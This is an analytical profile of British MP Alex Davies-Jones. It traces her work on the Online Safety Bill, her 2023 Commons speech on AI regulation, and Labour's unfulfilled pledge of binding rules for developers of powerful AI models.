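# Alex Davies-Jones on online safety and AI regulation

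## Alex Davies-Jones's posts and the record of her views

Alex Davies-Jones is a British Labour politician who has been the MP for Pontypridd, in South Wales, since December 2019. From late 2021 to late 2023, with Labour in opposition, she spoke for the party on technology policy and led its work in the House of Commons on the Online Safety Bill. In October 2023 the Bill became the Online Safety Act, which gives online platforms and search engines duties over illegal content and content harmful to children. She has been a justice minister since July 2024, apart from ten weeks out of government in 2026. Her job covers victims of crime and violence against women and girls, the government's category for crimes such as rape, domestic abuse, stalking and intimate image abuse.

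Both jobs have involved artificial intelligence. As a technology spokesperson, she commented on how the UK should regulate AI, but the government then had no AI bill for her to amend. As a justice minister, she has dealt with criminal offences covering sexually explicit deepfakes, which are images or films, made or altered by software, that appear to show a real person nude or in a sexual act.

### Posts and dates

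Four of Davies-Jones's posts have been in opposition or government teams. A shadow minister is an opposition MP whom the party leader appoints to speak for the party on one minister's subjects.

| Post | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| MP for Pontypridd | 12 December 2019 | still in post |
| Shadow minister for Northern Ireland | 26 February 2021 | 4 December 2021 |
| Shadow minister for tech and the digital economy (also for gambling until 5 September 2023) | 4 December 2021 | 27 November 2023 |
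| Shadow minister for domestic violence and safeguarding | 27 November 2023 | the general election of July 2024 |
| Justice minister | 9 July 2024 | 12 May 2026 |
| Justice minister | 22 July 2026 | still in post |

UK Parliament's page *Alex Davies-Jones* confirms the date of her election, and her official government profile, *Alex Davies-Jones MP*, confirms both spells as a minister. The dates of her shadow posts come from *Alex Davies-Jones* on TheyWorkForYou, an independent website that tracks the work of MPs. The site lists her last shadow post as ending on 30 May 2024, when Parliament dissolved for the election. Counting the post as lasting until Labour's victory in July makes no practical difference, because she could not have spoken in the Commons between those dates.

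She left the digital post in November 2023, a month after the Online Safety Act became law and some months before Labour published its election manifesto, which promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In a debate before the election, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *12 Alex Davies-Jones debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*, she referred to her "previous role as the shadow tech and digital economy Minister". According to *Alex Davies-Jones MP*, a speaker profile from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), an international non-profit, she took online safety into the domestic violence brief on the grounds that online hatred and misogyny fall disproportionately on women. She therefore still had a party brief on online safety when she spoke about it in early 2024, but she did not have one on AI.

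### The technology brief

When Labour gave her the digital post in December 2021, Computer Weekly's *Labour reshuffle expands shadow ministerial team on digital, technology and innovation policy* remarked that she had no apparent background in technology. She had worked as a parliamentary researcher and as a press officer for a surveyors' professional body. But she had already spent a year and a half on the Commons culture committee, the select committee (a cross-party group of MPs that examines a department or a subject) closest to her new job. UK Parliament's *Alex Davies-Jones* lists her as a member of that committee and its sub-committee for online harms and disinformation from 11 May 2020 to 7 March 2022. She also sat on another select committee, Women and Equalities, from March 2020 to February 2022.

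Davies-Jones's job was narrower than its title suggested. Computer Weekly reported that Chi Onwurah, an engineer who had worked at the communications regulator Ofcom, had handled most of Labour's technology policy alone until the reshuffle. The party then split the work between three people. Onwurah kept science, research and digital; Chris Elmore took media, data and digital infrastructure; and Davies-Jones took technology policy, online safety, international strategy, gambling and the related legislation. The minister opposite her was first Chris Philp, then Damian Collins and then Paul Scully, all within two years.

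AI policy belonged to both sides of that split, because the government's Office for AI answered to two departments. Onwurah shadowed the science minister, who oversaw the office for one of them. Davies-Jones shadowed the Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy, whose official job description also lists the Office for AI, alongside online harms and digital regulation. So AI was part of her brief, but at the start she shared it with Onwurah, who knew the technology better.

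### Resignation and return in 2026

Davies-Jones resigned on 12 May 2026, days after heavy Labour losses in the elections to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, and across the UK. Wingate and Lloyd (2026), in *Welsh Labour MP resigns*, quoted her letter to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. She wrote that she was proud of what she had delivered but that "we have needed to do more", that the voters had spoken, and that Starmer should set a timetable for leaving. The Law Society Gazette quoted another line calling for "bold, radical action". In June, in Sky News' *Former victims minister urges PM to meet Epstein survivors* (2026), she said Starmer's approach to survivors of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had been "one of many factors". None of these published reasons concerns AI or online platforms. Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, who resigned the same day, did object to delays in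 measures to stop children taking explicit images of themselves. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Non-lawyer new British justice minister* (2026) reported, and Davies-Jones returned to her old department two days later.

Her title is now Minister for Victims, Violence Against Women and Girls and International Justice. Besides the subjects in the title, *Alex Davies-Jones MP* lists these responsibilities:

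- criminal law, and rape and serious sexual offences
- witnesses and vulnerable people in the justice system
- the Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority, which pays victims of violent crime
- the Hillsborough Law, a bill on the honesty of public officials, named after the 1989 stadium disaster
- coroners, inquiries and death management
- probate, except its fees
- miscarriages of justice, and the commission that reviews possible wrongful convictions
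- devolution and the Union

The list includes neither AI regulation nor the Online Safety Act. Burnham gave AI to Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet as Minister for Artificial Intelligence, according to the government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). Davies-Jones can address AI through criminal law, by working on what it should be a crime to make or share, but another minister decides what developers of AI models must do.

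### How a bill passes, and what a shadow minister can do about it

Davies-Jones made most of her statements about technology while Parliament was examining a bill, and the stage of the bill affects how to read them. *The legislative process in parliament*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a think tank, describes the stages. At second reading, MPs debate the principle of a bill but cannot change its wording. A public bill committee, made up of MPs in proportion to their parties' strength in the House, then goes through the text clause by clause, sometimes after hearing witnesses. At report stage, any MP can propose changes, and the Speaker chooses which ones the House will debate and vote on. Third reading is a short final debate and a vote. The bill then goes to the House of Lords, and if the Lords amend it, the Commons must accept the amendments, reject them or offer alternatives.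 The two Houses pass the text back and forth until they agree, and it becomes law with royal assent.

The Online Safety Bill went to a public bill committee twice, and Davies-Jones sat on it both times, from 18 May to 28 June 2022 and from 7 to 15 December 2022, according to UK Parliament. The second time, the House had sent parts of the Bill back to committee after that stage had ended, which is called recommittal. Ministers used the recommittal to rewrite some of the Bill's most disputed clauses.

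A government with a majority rarely loses a vote in committee, and almost all successful amendments are tabled by the government. The Institute for Government notes that when ministers like the idea behind an opposition amendment, they normally reject the opposition's wording and bring their own version at report stage. A list of Davies-Jones's defeated amendments would therefore understate her influence if ministers later took up the ideas. The list could also overstate her influence, because campaigners, peers and government backbenchers often press for the same change, and a government amendment does not show who persuaded the minister. Not every amendment is a settled demand, since MPs often table one to make a minister explain a clause and withdraw it once they have an answer.

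Outside the committee room, a shadow minister can question ministers orally or in writing, speak for the party in debates and help to write its policy. The official opposition also chooses the subject of debate on 17 days in each session. A motion that is voted down can still influence policy. The Institute for Government's *Official opposition* gives the example of a Labour motion to extend free school meals through a school holiday, which the Commons rejected in October 2020 before the government later reversed its position. But shadow ministers have little contact with the civil service, so they draft without the officials and lawyers who support a minister. The Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated to Labour, calls their lack of control over the timetable the biggest obstacle to effective opposition. Davies-Jones could raise AI in a debate on the Online Safety Bill, but she could not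 make the government introduce an AI bill.

### What the Online Safety Bill set out to do

Before the Bill, platforms in the UK largely wrote and policed their own rules. A company that hosted illegal material generally became liable only once it knew about it. The Bill requires platforms and search engines to act earlier, by assessing the risk that people will encounter illegal content on their services and taking proportionate steps to reduce it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some lawful material, such as pornography and posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

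The Bill that ministers introduced in March 2022 would also have required the largest platforms to assess and address certain lawful content that could harm adults. These duties on "legal but harmful" content, as it became known, were the most contested part of the Bill. Ministers removed them at the recommittal, over Labour's objections.

Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting and telecommunications, is responsible for enforcement. It writes codes of practice that describe how companies can meet their duties, and it can demand information from them. It can fine a company that fails in its duties up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to restrict access to the service. Ofcom judges whether a company's systems are adequate and does not rule on individual posts, so much of the argument in committee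 was about risk assessments, definitions and the design of services.

The Act's duties apply to services and the content on them, whatever software produced that content. The Act can therefore cover AI output once somebody posts it on a platform, but it is not a law about AI models.

### What each kind of record can show

Davies-Jones contributed 96,645 words to debates on the Online Safety Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Bill Debates*. Her next largest total, on a bill about digital markets and consumer protection, is 34,350. Most of what she has said on technology is therefore frontbench speech, where her own opinion is hardest to identify. Shadow ministers state party policy, but they also help to develop it, according to the Institute for Government's *Shadow cabinet*, so some of Labour's positions on the Bill may well have begun with her. The debates alone do not show which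 ones, though a point she kept returning to when the party line did not require it is better evidence of her own view than a point she made once from a brief.

Interviews come closer to her own words. Late in 2021, shortly before Davies-Jones took the digital post, Hoffman asked her in *Generation Next*, a profile for the parliamentary magazine *The House*, whether she saw herself as a future culture secretary. She answered, "I don't know, maybe home secretary?" and said she was "really interested in violence against women and girls". She did not yet have a brief on that subject, so her later attention to it in the Online Safety Bill debates cannot be only because she was following instructions. This evidence is modest, because in the same answer she also named the environment department, infrastructure and animal welfare, and she did not mention technology.

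In an interview, a speaker may go further than colleagues have agreed. In August 2026 Davies-Jones suggested on the BBC's *Newsnight* that a public inquiry into Epstein's activities in the UK was possible. AJ Bell's *UK PM "not considering" public inquiry into Epstein's UK activities* reports that the Press Association then learned that the prime minister's office was not actively considering one. Her remark is reasonable evidence that she was open to an inquiry, but a poor guide to what the government would do.

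Ministerial statements, by contrast, are subject to collective responsibility. Under this convention, which the Institute for Government's *Collective responsibility* describes, ministers may argue in private, but once the Cabinet has agreed a position they must support it or resign. Prime ministers sometimes tolerate lapses in interviews and enforce the rule most strictly in parliamentary votes. When Davies-Jones announces a new offence at the despatch box, she is giving the agreed policy of the whole government, which other departments will have helped to shape. Her statement is reliable evidence of what the government has decided and what she was willing to defend in public, but it does not show whether the idea was hers or whether she would have preferred something stronger.

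She has been an MP without a frontbench line to follow only twice, from her election until February 2021 and for the ten weeks between her resignation and her return. During the second period she told Sky News that the government's pledge to halve violence against women and girls within a decade "doesn't happen without action". She could hardly have been so blunt two months earlier, when she was the minister responsible for that pledge.

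## Speeches and amendments on the Online Safety Bill

Davies-Jones closed the second reading debate for Labour on 19 April 2022. She welcomed the Bill and Ofcom's role in it, but said that years of delay meant it no longer led the world. According to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022), she complained that the Bill did not define "legal but harmful" content, sorted platforms by size instead of risk, and left too much detail to later regulations. She also said it concentrated on removing bad material, when she wanted services to be "safe by design". Her criticisms over the next 17 months followed similar lines.

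Davies-Jones won very little in committee in May and June 2022. *What's next?* (Woods, Perrin and colleagues, 2022), a review for the charitable foundation Carnegie UK, described the government's strategy as accepting no opposition amendments. Labour had tried in committee to make the bill cover "breadcrumbing", in which abusers leave trails that lead to child abuse material without posting anything illegal themselves. Children's charities had pressed for the same change. Ministers refused, then brought their own amendments on breadcrumbing at report stage in July. Davies-Jones welcomed them but thought Labour's wording was tighter.

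On the committee's last day, 28 June, she moved a new clause that would have required a government report on the harms of deepfakes. She asked the minister, Chris Philp, whether platforms would hesitate to remove a fake video of a politician just before an election, because clause 15 required them to take account of "content of democratic importance". Philp replied that a fake could not be genuine democratic content, and that the Bill already covered illegal deepfakes. He assumed that a platform could tell the video was fake, which was the difficulty she had raised. She withdrew the clause without a vote.

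### The removal of the "legal but harmful" duties

These duties were in clauses 12 and 13 and applied only to the largest platforms, which the Bill called category 1. Clause 12 covered the risk assessment. Clause 13 required a platform to set out in its terms of service how it would treat each kind of harmful content, and to apply those terms consistently. Ministers would specify the kinds of content in regulations. Their provisional list of July 2022 included abuse and harassment, material promoting self-harm or eating disorders, and demonstrably false health claims, such as advice to drink bleach as a cure for cancer.

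These clauses did not require platforms to remove lawful content. Richard Wronka of Ofcom told the committee in May 2022 that the duties were "more a transparency and accountability measure". In January 2023 Labour tried to restore the duties through its new clause 6, under which a platform could remove the content, restrict it, stop recommending it, recommend it or leave it alone.

Michelle Donelan, who became culture secretary in September 2022, announced in November that the duties would be removed. She argued that they created a category of speech between legal and illegal, with different rules online than offline. Paul Scully, the junior minister in charge of the recommitted Bill, told the committee on 13 December that governments should not decide which lawful content is harmful to adults, because companies might respond by removing it (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Bill (First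 sitting)*, 2022). David Davis, a Conservative backbencher, had made the same point in July, warning that the Bill could become the "biggest accidental curtailment of free speech in modern history" because firms facing huge fines would "err on the side of censorship whenever they are in doubt".

Damian Collins made a different argument. He had briefly been the minister responsible for the Bill, and had chaired the joint committee of MPs and peers that examined the draft and unanimously recommended dropping the provisions. Collins did not think the duties infringed free speech, because they never required anyone to remove lawful speech. He objected to them because they relied on a further list drawn up by ministers, and he wanted enforcement to rest on offences that Parliament had approved or on a platform's own published terms.

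The government called its replacement the "triple shield":

- All services must tackle illegal content.
- The largest platforms must enforce their own terms of service, and may remove lawful content or ban users only in line with those terms.
- The largest platforms must offer adults tools to reduce how much they see of certain lawful content. The list covers material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and abuse or incitement to hatred based on race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment.

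Davies-Jones argued that the provisions should have stayed. Without risk assessments, she said, users and researchers would not know what dangers a platform had found. She said that people do not stop being vulnerable at 18, and that children whom a platform mistook for adults would lose protection too. She also objected that the filter put the work on users and would only hide material from those who switched it on, while it kept spreading among everyone else. She accused ministers of giving in to vested interests. Carnegie UK also argued for keeping the provisions, in written evidence published by UK Parliament.

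She overstated some of this when she told the committee that the changes would leave self-harm messaging, eating disorder content, disinformation and abuse all "untouched". The new tools dealt with most of these, but not disinformation.

Her main argument was that terms of service are a weak foundation because a company can rewrite them. Twitter, which Elon Musk had just bought, had stopped enforcing its Covid misinformation rules in late November, after suspending at least 11,000 accounts under them. This is a good example against the triple shield, but it is nearly as good against the clauses she was defending, because clause 13 would also have let Musk drop the policy. It would only have required him to assess the risk first and tell users what he had decided.

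The free-speech case has a similar weakness. If the threat of fines pushes companies to remove too much, it still does so under the triple shield, which also makes them enforce their terms of service. The change removed the official list of lawful but harmful content, and with it the pressure a government puts on companies by naming a kind of speech as harmful. How much that mattered depends on how platforms would have reacted to the list, which nobody had tested.

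The committee voted 9 to 6 against keeping each clause, as Streetguide's *Online Safety Bill (Second sitting)* (2022), a transcript of the afternoon session, shows. Davies-Jones then tried to improve the third shield. One amendment would have added content that incites hateful extremism, gives false information about climate change or is harmful to health. Scully answered that "harmful to health" was so broad that it might catch useful medical advice, and that the climate category would make companies "arbiters of truth". Davies-Jones said she would rather have a flexible list than one fixed in the Bill, although at second reading she had asked for the definitions to be written into the Bill so that Parliament could examine them.

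Another of her amendments would have switched the filtering tools on by default. She argued that anyone who wanted to see the material could easily turn them off, while a person in a mental health crisis might not think to turn them on. Scully said that adults should make that choice themselves and that companies were free to set the default. Davies-Jones replied that there would be no need for a Bill "if companies did the right thing". She forced a vote and lost.

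Labour tried again when the Bill returned to the Commons on 17 January 2023. Its new clauses 5 to 7 would have restored the duties under a wider heading, harm to "adults and society". New clause 4 went beyond anything ministers had deleted, letting Ofcom set minimum standards for terms of service and order a platform to change terms that fell short. That answered Davies-Jones's worry about Musk, but also came much closer to what the free-speech critics feared, a regulator deciding how platforms must treat lawful speech. The Commons rejected new clause 4 by 310 votes to 242. It also rejected, by 316 to 237, an SNP amendment she supported that would have turned the tools on by default. *Online Safety Bill Remaining Stages*, by the Labour MP Valerie Vaz, gives both results.

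The Act keeps the triple shield, and its list of content leaves out health, climate and extremism. Changes in the Lords moved it some way towards Davies-Jones's position. The largest platforms must offer adult users an early choice about whether to have the tools on. They must also assess how likely adults are to come across the listed content and summarise the findings in their terms of service, which restores part of the transparency she had wanted to save.

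### Platform systems and the harmful communications offence

Davies-Jones often said that the Bill should target how platforms spread content rather than the content itself. She told the recommitted committee that platforms can control how speech spreads but not what people say. In her example, a post glorifying Hitler by "Joe Bloggs in Hackney" does little harm if nobody reads it, but the same words from the rapper Kanye West go to 30 million followers. She argued that rules about amplification would therefore prevent more harm, and would threaten free speech less because they would not depend on taking posts down. Her position was coherent, and she held it from second reading onwards, but the example does not fit it perfectly. West's followers had chosen to follow him, so changing a recommendation algorithm would probably have cut his audience by less than she implied.

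The position is harder to reconcile with her defence of the harmful communications offence. Clause 151 would have made it a crime to send a message intending to cause someone serious distress, if there was a real and substantial risk of doing so and the sender had no reasonable excuse. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, had designed the offence, and in June 2022 Philp told the committee that it was right to follow the commission's advice. The government removed the offence in December, which Davies-Jones rightly called a U-turn. In the same speech she said that MPs should be tackling algorithms "rather than the content itself".

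Davies-Jones's wish to keep the offence in clause 151 was in tension with her wish for a Bill about systems. The aims are compatible in principle, because criminal law deals with the person who sends a message and regulation deals with the platform that carries it. Under the Bill, however, as Philp had explained in committee, an offence with an individual as its victim automatically counted towards the platforms' duties on illegal content. Keeping clause 151 would therefore have required moderators to judge single messages by their likely effect and the sender's intention. In July Davies-Jones had herself objected to a government clause that made platforms look for evidence of a sender's state of mind, because she expected companies to use it as an excuse for inaction.

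She also exaggerated the effect of dropping the offence when she said that hoax bomb threats, online pile-ons and posts telling people to drink bleach would spread "without any consequence". Bomb hoaxes had been a specific crime since 1977, and the Bill kept a new offence of sending knowingly false messages to cause harm. Scully also announced that the government would keep older communications offences it had planned to repeal. The change was made in the name of free speech, yet the older laws cover "grossly offensive" messages, a vaguer test that the Law Commission had wanted to replace. Pile-ons were her best example, although an offence based on one sender's intention would have been hard to use against hundreds of people sending one message each.

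The Act creates offences of sending threats, sending knowingly false messages intended to cause harm, and encouraging serious self-harm, but it has no general harmful communications offence.

### Criminal liability for directors

In December 2022 the Bill made senior managers personally liable only if their company failed to give Ofcom information. Davies-Jones said that this "misses the point entirely" and that directors should be personally liable for breaches of the safety duties, as they are in finance and in health and safety. She argued that fines were insignificant to people like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

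Davis intervened "on a point of fact" to say that Google's turnover was $69 billion, so a 10 per cent fine would be just under $7 billion, which was not a drop in the ocean "even to Elon Musk". Davies-Jones replied that money did not matter to these people, but being held to account did.

Davis's figure was one quarter's revenue, the roughly $69 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took between July and September 2022. In 2021, its last full year at the time of the debate, Alphabet took about $258 billion. If all of that counted, the maximum fine would have been about $25.8 billion, nearly four times what Davis said and about a third of Alphabet's profit for the year. "A drop in the ocean" was plainly wrong for Google, and Davis weakened his own case by understating the maximum fine.

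Her claim about fines was less wrong for Musk. Twitter's revenue in 2021 was about $5.1 billion, so the maximum fine would be roughly $510 million for a company he had just bought for $44 billion. Her stronger argument, which did not depend on these sums, was that a company's shareholders bear a fine, whereas a prison sentence falls on the person who made the decision. She relied on that argument after Davis challenged her on the money, but she did not explain why fines of this size would fail to change a company's behaviour.

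By 17 January Conservative backbenchers were also calling for criminal liability. Their new clause 2 would have made it a crime for a company to breach its duties to protect children, with up to two years in prison for managers who had consented to the breach or caused it by neglect. They withdrew it after ministers promised their own version. Davies-Jones called this a U-turn and said that the Commons had voted down exactly the same amendment before Christmas, though new clause 2 was narrower than what she had asked for in December because it covered only the duties to children. The Conservative John Hayes thought the government deserved credit for listening.

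The Act is narrower still. A company commits an offence if, without a reasonable excuse, it fails to comply with an order Ofcom made after finding it in breach of certain duties to protect children. Officers of the company who consented to that failure, or whose neglect caused it, can go to prison for up to two years. This goes well beyond the information offences she had criticised, but directors still get a warning before they face prosecution, and the offence covers only some of the safety duties.

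### Sorting platforms by size

The Bill placed its heaviest duties on category 1 services, which had to have a large number of users. Davies-Jones called this requirement arbitrary. At second reading, she said that small sites such as 4chan and BitChute have users who are "highly motivated to promote extremely dangerous content", and that Ofcom should categorise services by risk.

She put the idea to Ofcom officials when they gave evidence on 24 May 2022. Wronka said that a purely risk-based system might not be workable with so many services to sort; the committee had heard that there could be 25,000. Davies-Jones then asked whether a small platform that grew quickly while spreading harmful material could carry on while Ofcom moved it into a higher category. Wronka answered that the duties on illegal content and, where relevant, on protecting children would apply to it from the start, and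 that the category mainly decided whether the "legal but harmful" duties applied.

His answer only partly meets her complaint. Much of the material that worried her on small extremist sites was lawful, so a site's category did matter, though less so after ministers removed the "legal but harmful" duties. Moving 4chan into category 1 would now mainly require it to enforce its own rules and offer filters, which would do little about users who go there for the extreme material.

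Collins, then the minister, told her in July 2022 that he personally agreed the categories needed another look. The Lords made the change, and the Commons accepted it in September 2023. Under the Act, ministers can put a service in category 1 because of its features alone, however few users it has, but they have not done so. The 2025 regulations set the threshold at 34 million UK users for a service that recommends content, or 7 million if users can also share posts. Davies-Jones had called this kind of size-based rule "utterly inexplicable" in opposition, but by then she was a minister, bound by collective responsibility to support it.

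### Ofcom's independence, media literacy and complaints

Clause 40 let the Secretary of State direct Ofcom to change its draft codes of practice, including on grounds of public policy. Davies-Jones described the Bill's ministerial powers as a "shameless attempt at power-grabbing". Ofcom's witness, Kevin Bakhurst, told her that directions on national security and terrorism were appropriate, but that the wider grounds worried the regulator. In July 2022 the government promised to limit the power to exceptional circumstances. Davies-Jones welcomed the promise but complained that MPs would not see the wording before the Bill went to the Lords. The Act limits the general power to exceptional reasons, such as national security, public safety and public health.

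Labour was less strict about limiting ministers' powers in its own clauses. New clause 7 of January 2023 would have let the Secretary of State designate, by regulations, which lawful content was harmful to adults and society, although Davies-Jones had said at second reading that the government of the day should not control what people can see online. Parliament would have had a say over the regulations, and platforms could have left the content up.

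In December 2022, Davies-Jones supported two new clauses that would have restored media literacy duties to the Bill. She called media literacy, people's ability to judge what they see online, "the first line of defence" against false information. Scully pointed to work Ofcom and his department were already doing. The Lords later secured further measures, and the Act gives Ofcom specific duties to help the public recognise disinformation and to publish a media literacy strategy.

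On 17 January 2023, Davies-Jones moved new clause 1, which dealt with complaints. Users unhappy with how a platform had handled a complaint had no independent body to appeal to, which she called "a classic case of David and Goliath". Under the clause, as printed in Streetguide's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), the Secretary of State would have had to publish a report within six months of the complaints duties taking effect. The report would have covered how platforms were meeting those duties, which body should hear appeals, and how to pay for the system, possibly through an annual charge on platforms. The clause would not have created an ombudsman, and she withdrew it at the end of the debate. The Act similarly requires Ofcom to report on complaints procedures, and allows ministers to later require the largest platforms to offer independent dispute resolution.

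### Her verdict on the Bill

As the Bill was about to leave the Commons in January 2023, Davies-Jones said in a speech recorded by Parallel Parliament that it was "in a much worse position than when it was first introduced". She nevertheless committed Labour to supporting it at third reading, because "each day of inaction allows more harm to spread online". She also said that MPs had reached the limit of what they could do and that Labour would look to the Lords. A month earlier she had told the committee that a regulator with some powers was better than nothing.

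That judgement proved sound, since most of the progress on her demands came in the Lords. When the Bill returned to the Commons on 12 September 2023, one remaining dispute was about design. Peers wanted services to consider how their own features put children at risk, for example by letting adults search for and contact other users. The Commons offered compromise wording, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *UK House of Commons responds to House of Lords amendments* (2023). Section 1 of the Act now states that its duties seek to make services "safe by design". Davies-Jones had used that phrase at second reading, and many campaigners had used it before her.

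## Statements on AI and Labour's promise of binding rules

On 29 June 2023, while the Online Safety Bill was in the Lords, Davies-Jones closed for Labour in a Commons debate on AI that the Conservative backbencher Matt Warman had secured. The House was not considering an AI bill, so she could criticise the government's approach without drafting an alternative.

She was criticising the AI White Paper, a policy document the government had published three months earlier. It contained five principles, which Scully's written answer of 4 July, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists as safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and "contestability and redress". Existing regulators would apply them in their own sectors. Ministers planned to leave the principles without legal force at first, as LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) later reported.

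### The speech of 29 June 2023

Davies-Jones began her speech *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) with the benefits of AI. She said that it already contributed about £3.7 billion to the UK economy, and mentioned robots working with the armed forces, apps for women's health and software that could make work more flexible. She said Labour wanted AI in everyday services, to speed up welfare claims or diagnose hospital patients. She asked whether the gains would go to "those who already hold wealth and power" or to start-ups, patients and workers.

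Davies-Jones accused ministers of being slow both to exploit AI and to regulate it. Her only evidence that other countries were "light years ahead" was a weak and confusing example about Israel's emergency services, in which she credited AI with combining the services and then praised separate phone numbers for each.

Her best-known line concerned the White Paper's "test and learn" approach, which she said "essentially translates to 'hurt first, fix later'". The objection is fair where a mistake does serious damage before a regulator notices it. But existing law still applied while regulators learned, so an employer whose recruitment software discriminated against women would still have been breaking equality law.

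Davies-Jones said the government's plan placed no new obligations on public bodies to be transparent about their use of AI. She wanted AI tools to meet standards of accuracy and non-discrimination, and people to have a way to challenge decisions that went wrong. The White Paper's principles covered most of this, so she went too far in saying that ministers had "failed even to cover the basics". But her complaint still had substance, because the principles had no legal force and so gave nobody a right of appeal.

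She also called the White Paper out of date, but the passage she quoted was an ordinary remark about progress and did not show that the policy had aged. In the paper's foreword, Michelle Donelan, by then the technology secretary, had imagined the NHS saving lives with AI "unimaginable just a few decades ago". Davies-Jones took this as proof that the government was not forward-thinking.

She said very little about the gravest risks. She told the Commons that Labour recognised people's worries about risks "from the immediate to the existential", and that these called for careful handling. She did not say what the existential risks were, how likely she thought they were or what the government should do about them before moving on to the slow pace of consultations. Most of the speech was about jobs, skills, broadband and public services. She was willing to acknowledge existential risk from the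 front bench, but the remark is too brief to establish her position on it.

Her question about foundation models was the closest she came to the later Labour pledge. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used as the basis for many products. Davies-Jones referred to "growing calls" to regulate these models, observed that AI systems "are not built from nothing", and asked what assessment the minister had made of the merits of regulating them now. Her question implies a good argument for regulation. If hundreds of products depend on one model, a fault in it may reach all of them, while each sector's regulator sees only the products in its own sector. But she did not make that argument herself, and her question asked for an assessment without proposing a law.

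### The case for existing regulators

Paul Scully, the minister who had faced her on the recommitted Online Safety Bill, called her speech "word soup". His reply, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), did not answer the question about foundation models, but it did give the government's reasons for avoiding a new law:

- Regulators already knew their own sectors, and the government would support them with some central functions.
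- Broad principles about outcomes could cover risks that nobody had foreseen, so flexibility would keep the policy up to date.
- The government had consulted more than 130 organisations, and developers, business users and funders had praised the approach.
- AI crossed borders, so the UK needed international agreement, starting with a summit that autumn.

Three weeks later, ministers had not yet decided how to fill the gap Davies-Jones had asked about. Scully said in a written answer that the government was considering how its framework would apply to the different companies that develop and use AI, "with a particular focus on foundation models".

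In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and data, published a critical report on the government's plans. Davies-Jones responded in an interview with the political news site PoliticsHome, published as *Government Warned Against Allowing Big Tech Firms To "Dictate" AI Policy*. She said the autumn summit needed researchers, academics and people from civil society. Without them, she warned, the "big players" would dictate rules that suited themselves and not the public.

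Scully had given her some grounds for this worry, since two of the three groups he cited as praising the White Paper were developers and business users, whom new rules would bind. Robert Buckland, a former Conservative justice secretary, shared the worry, telling PoliticsHome that the government must not talk only to the larger companies. But Davies-Jones had herself cited the industry's needs in June, when she said that firms were "desperate for guidance" and that start-ups needed clarity. Her two positions are consistent if she wanted rules that helped small companies against large ones, which is how she had framed the choice in the Commons.

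The report she was responding to also made a stronger case against relying on existing regulators than she had made in June. Alex Lawrence-Archer, a data rights lawyer who contributed to it, noted that recruitment and employment have no dedicated regulator. Data protection and equality law may forbid a harmful use of AI at work, but the victim may never learn that anyone has broken the law. This answers Scully's first point, because a principle for regulators does little in a sector without a regulator.

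Davies-Jones said that "there needs to be some sort of regulation put in place urgently". She listed deepfakes, fraud, scams and the threat to democracy, and cited a warning about images made with AI from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child abuse images. She did not say whether she wanted a new regulator, a licence for developers or stronger powers for existing bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute had offered her detailed options, including an AI ombudsman, a legal duty to follow the government's principles, and more money for regulators. In the published remarks she took up only its call to involve civil society.

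Davies-Jones had proposed exact wording for the Online Safety Bill and forced votes on that wording, but her firmest commitment on AI in June was a new national body for skills.

### Peter Kyle's pledge

Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, promised that Labour would introduce binding rules for the companies with the most capable general-purpose AI models. He did so on 2 November 2023, as the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park was closing. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just announced an agreement to check the safety of new models before release. Sunak accepted that binding rules would probably become necessary, but he would not "rush to regulate".

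Kyle said that Labour would act urgently. His plan had three parts, two of which LBC reported; the third appears in the Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology*:

- Developers would have to tell the government before training a model above a certain level of capability.
- They would have to carry out safety tests under independent oversight.
- They would have to protect their information securely.

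Davies-Jones remained Labour's spokesperson on technology for another three and a half weeks, but the pledge to regulate foundation models came from Kyle and the party. She had asked whether to regulate such models, but in her June speech and July interview she did not say that developers of powerful models should have binding duties, and she mentioned none of the pledge's three requirements.

Kyle repeated the promise twice in 2024, after she had moved to domestic violence and safeguarding. In February, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*, he said Labour would replace the voluntary code agreed at Bletchley with a statutory one and require companies to "release all of the test data". He said politicians had been "behind the curve" on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Andrew Griffith, a Conservative minister, answered that Labour had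 no plan for balancing safety with growth.

At London Tech Week on 12 June 2024, Kyle was more reassuring. Davies quoted him in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* as saying that Labour did not "seek to disrupt the voluntary code". It would make the code's existing standards law, so that new companies had to meet them too, and would give the government's AI Safety Institute a legal basis. He was still promising legislation, but he now presented it to investors and executives mainly as a way of securing what leading companies had already accepted.

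Labour's manifesto for the July election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Davies-Jones stood on that manifesto, as did every other Labour candidate, so it commits her to the policy but shows little about her own opinion of it.

The wording became more cautious once Labour was in office. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Deniston, Edwards and Bond noted in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that the government's programme included no AI bill and that the briefing papers did not explain what the requirements would be.

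### No government bill by December 2026

By early December 2026, neither Keir Starmer's government nor Andy Burnham's had introduced the promised bill. In June 2025 the minister Chris Bryant, asked when proposals would come, told MPs that the government would introduce them "as soon as we have legislative proposals on AI" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In December 2025 an article on the Labour news site LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay.

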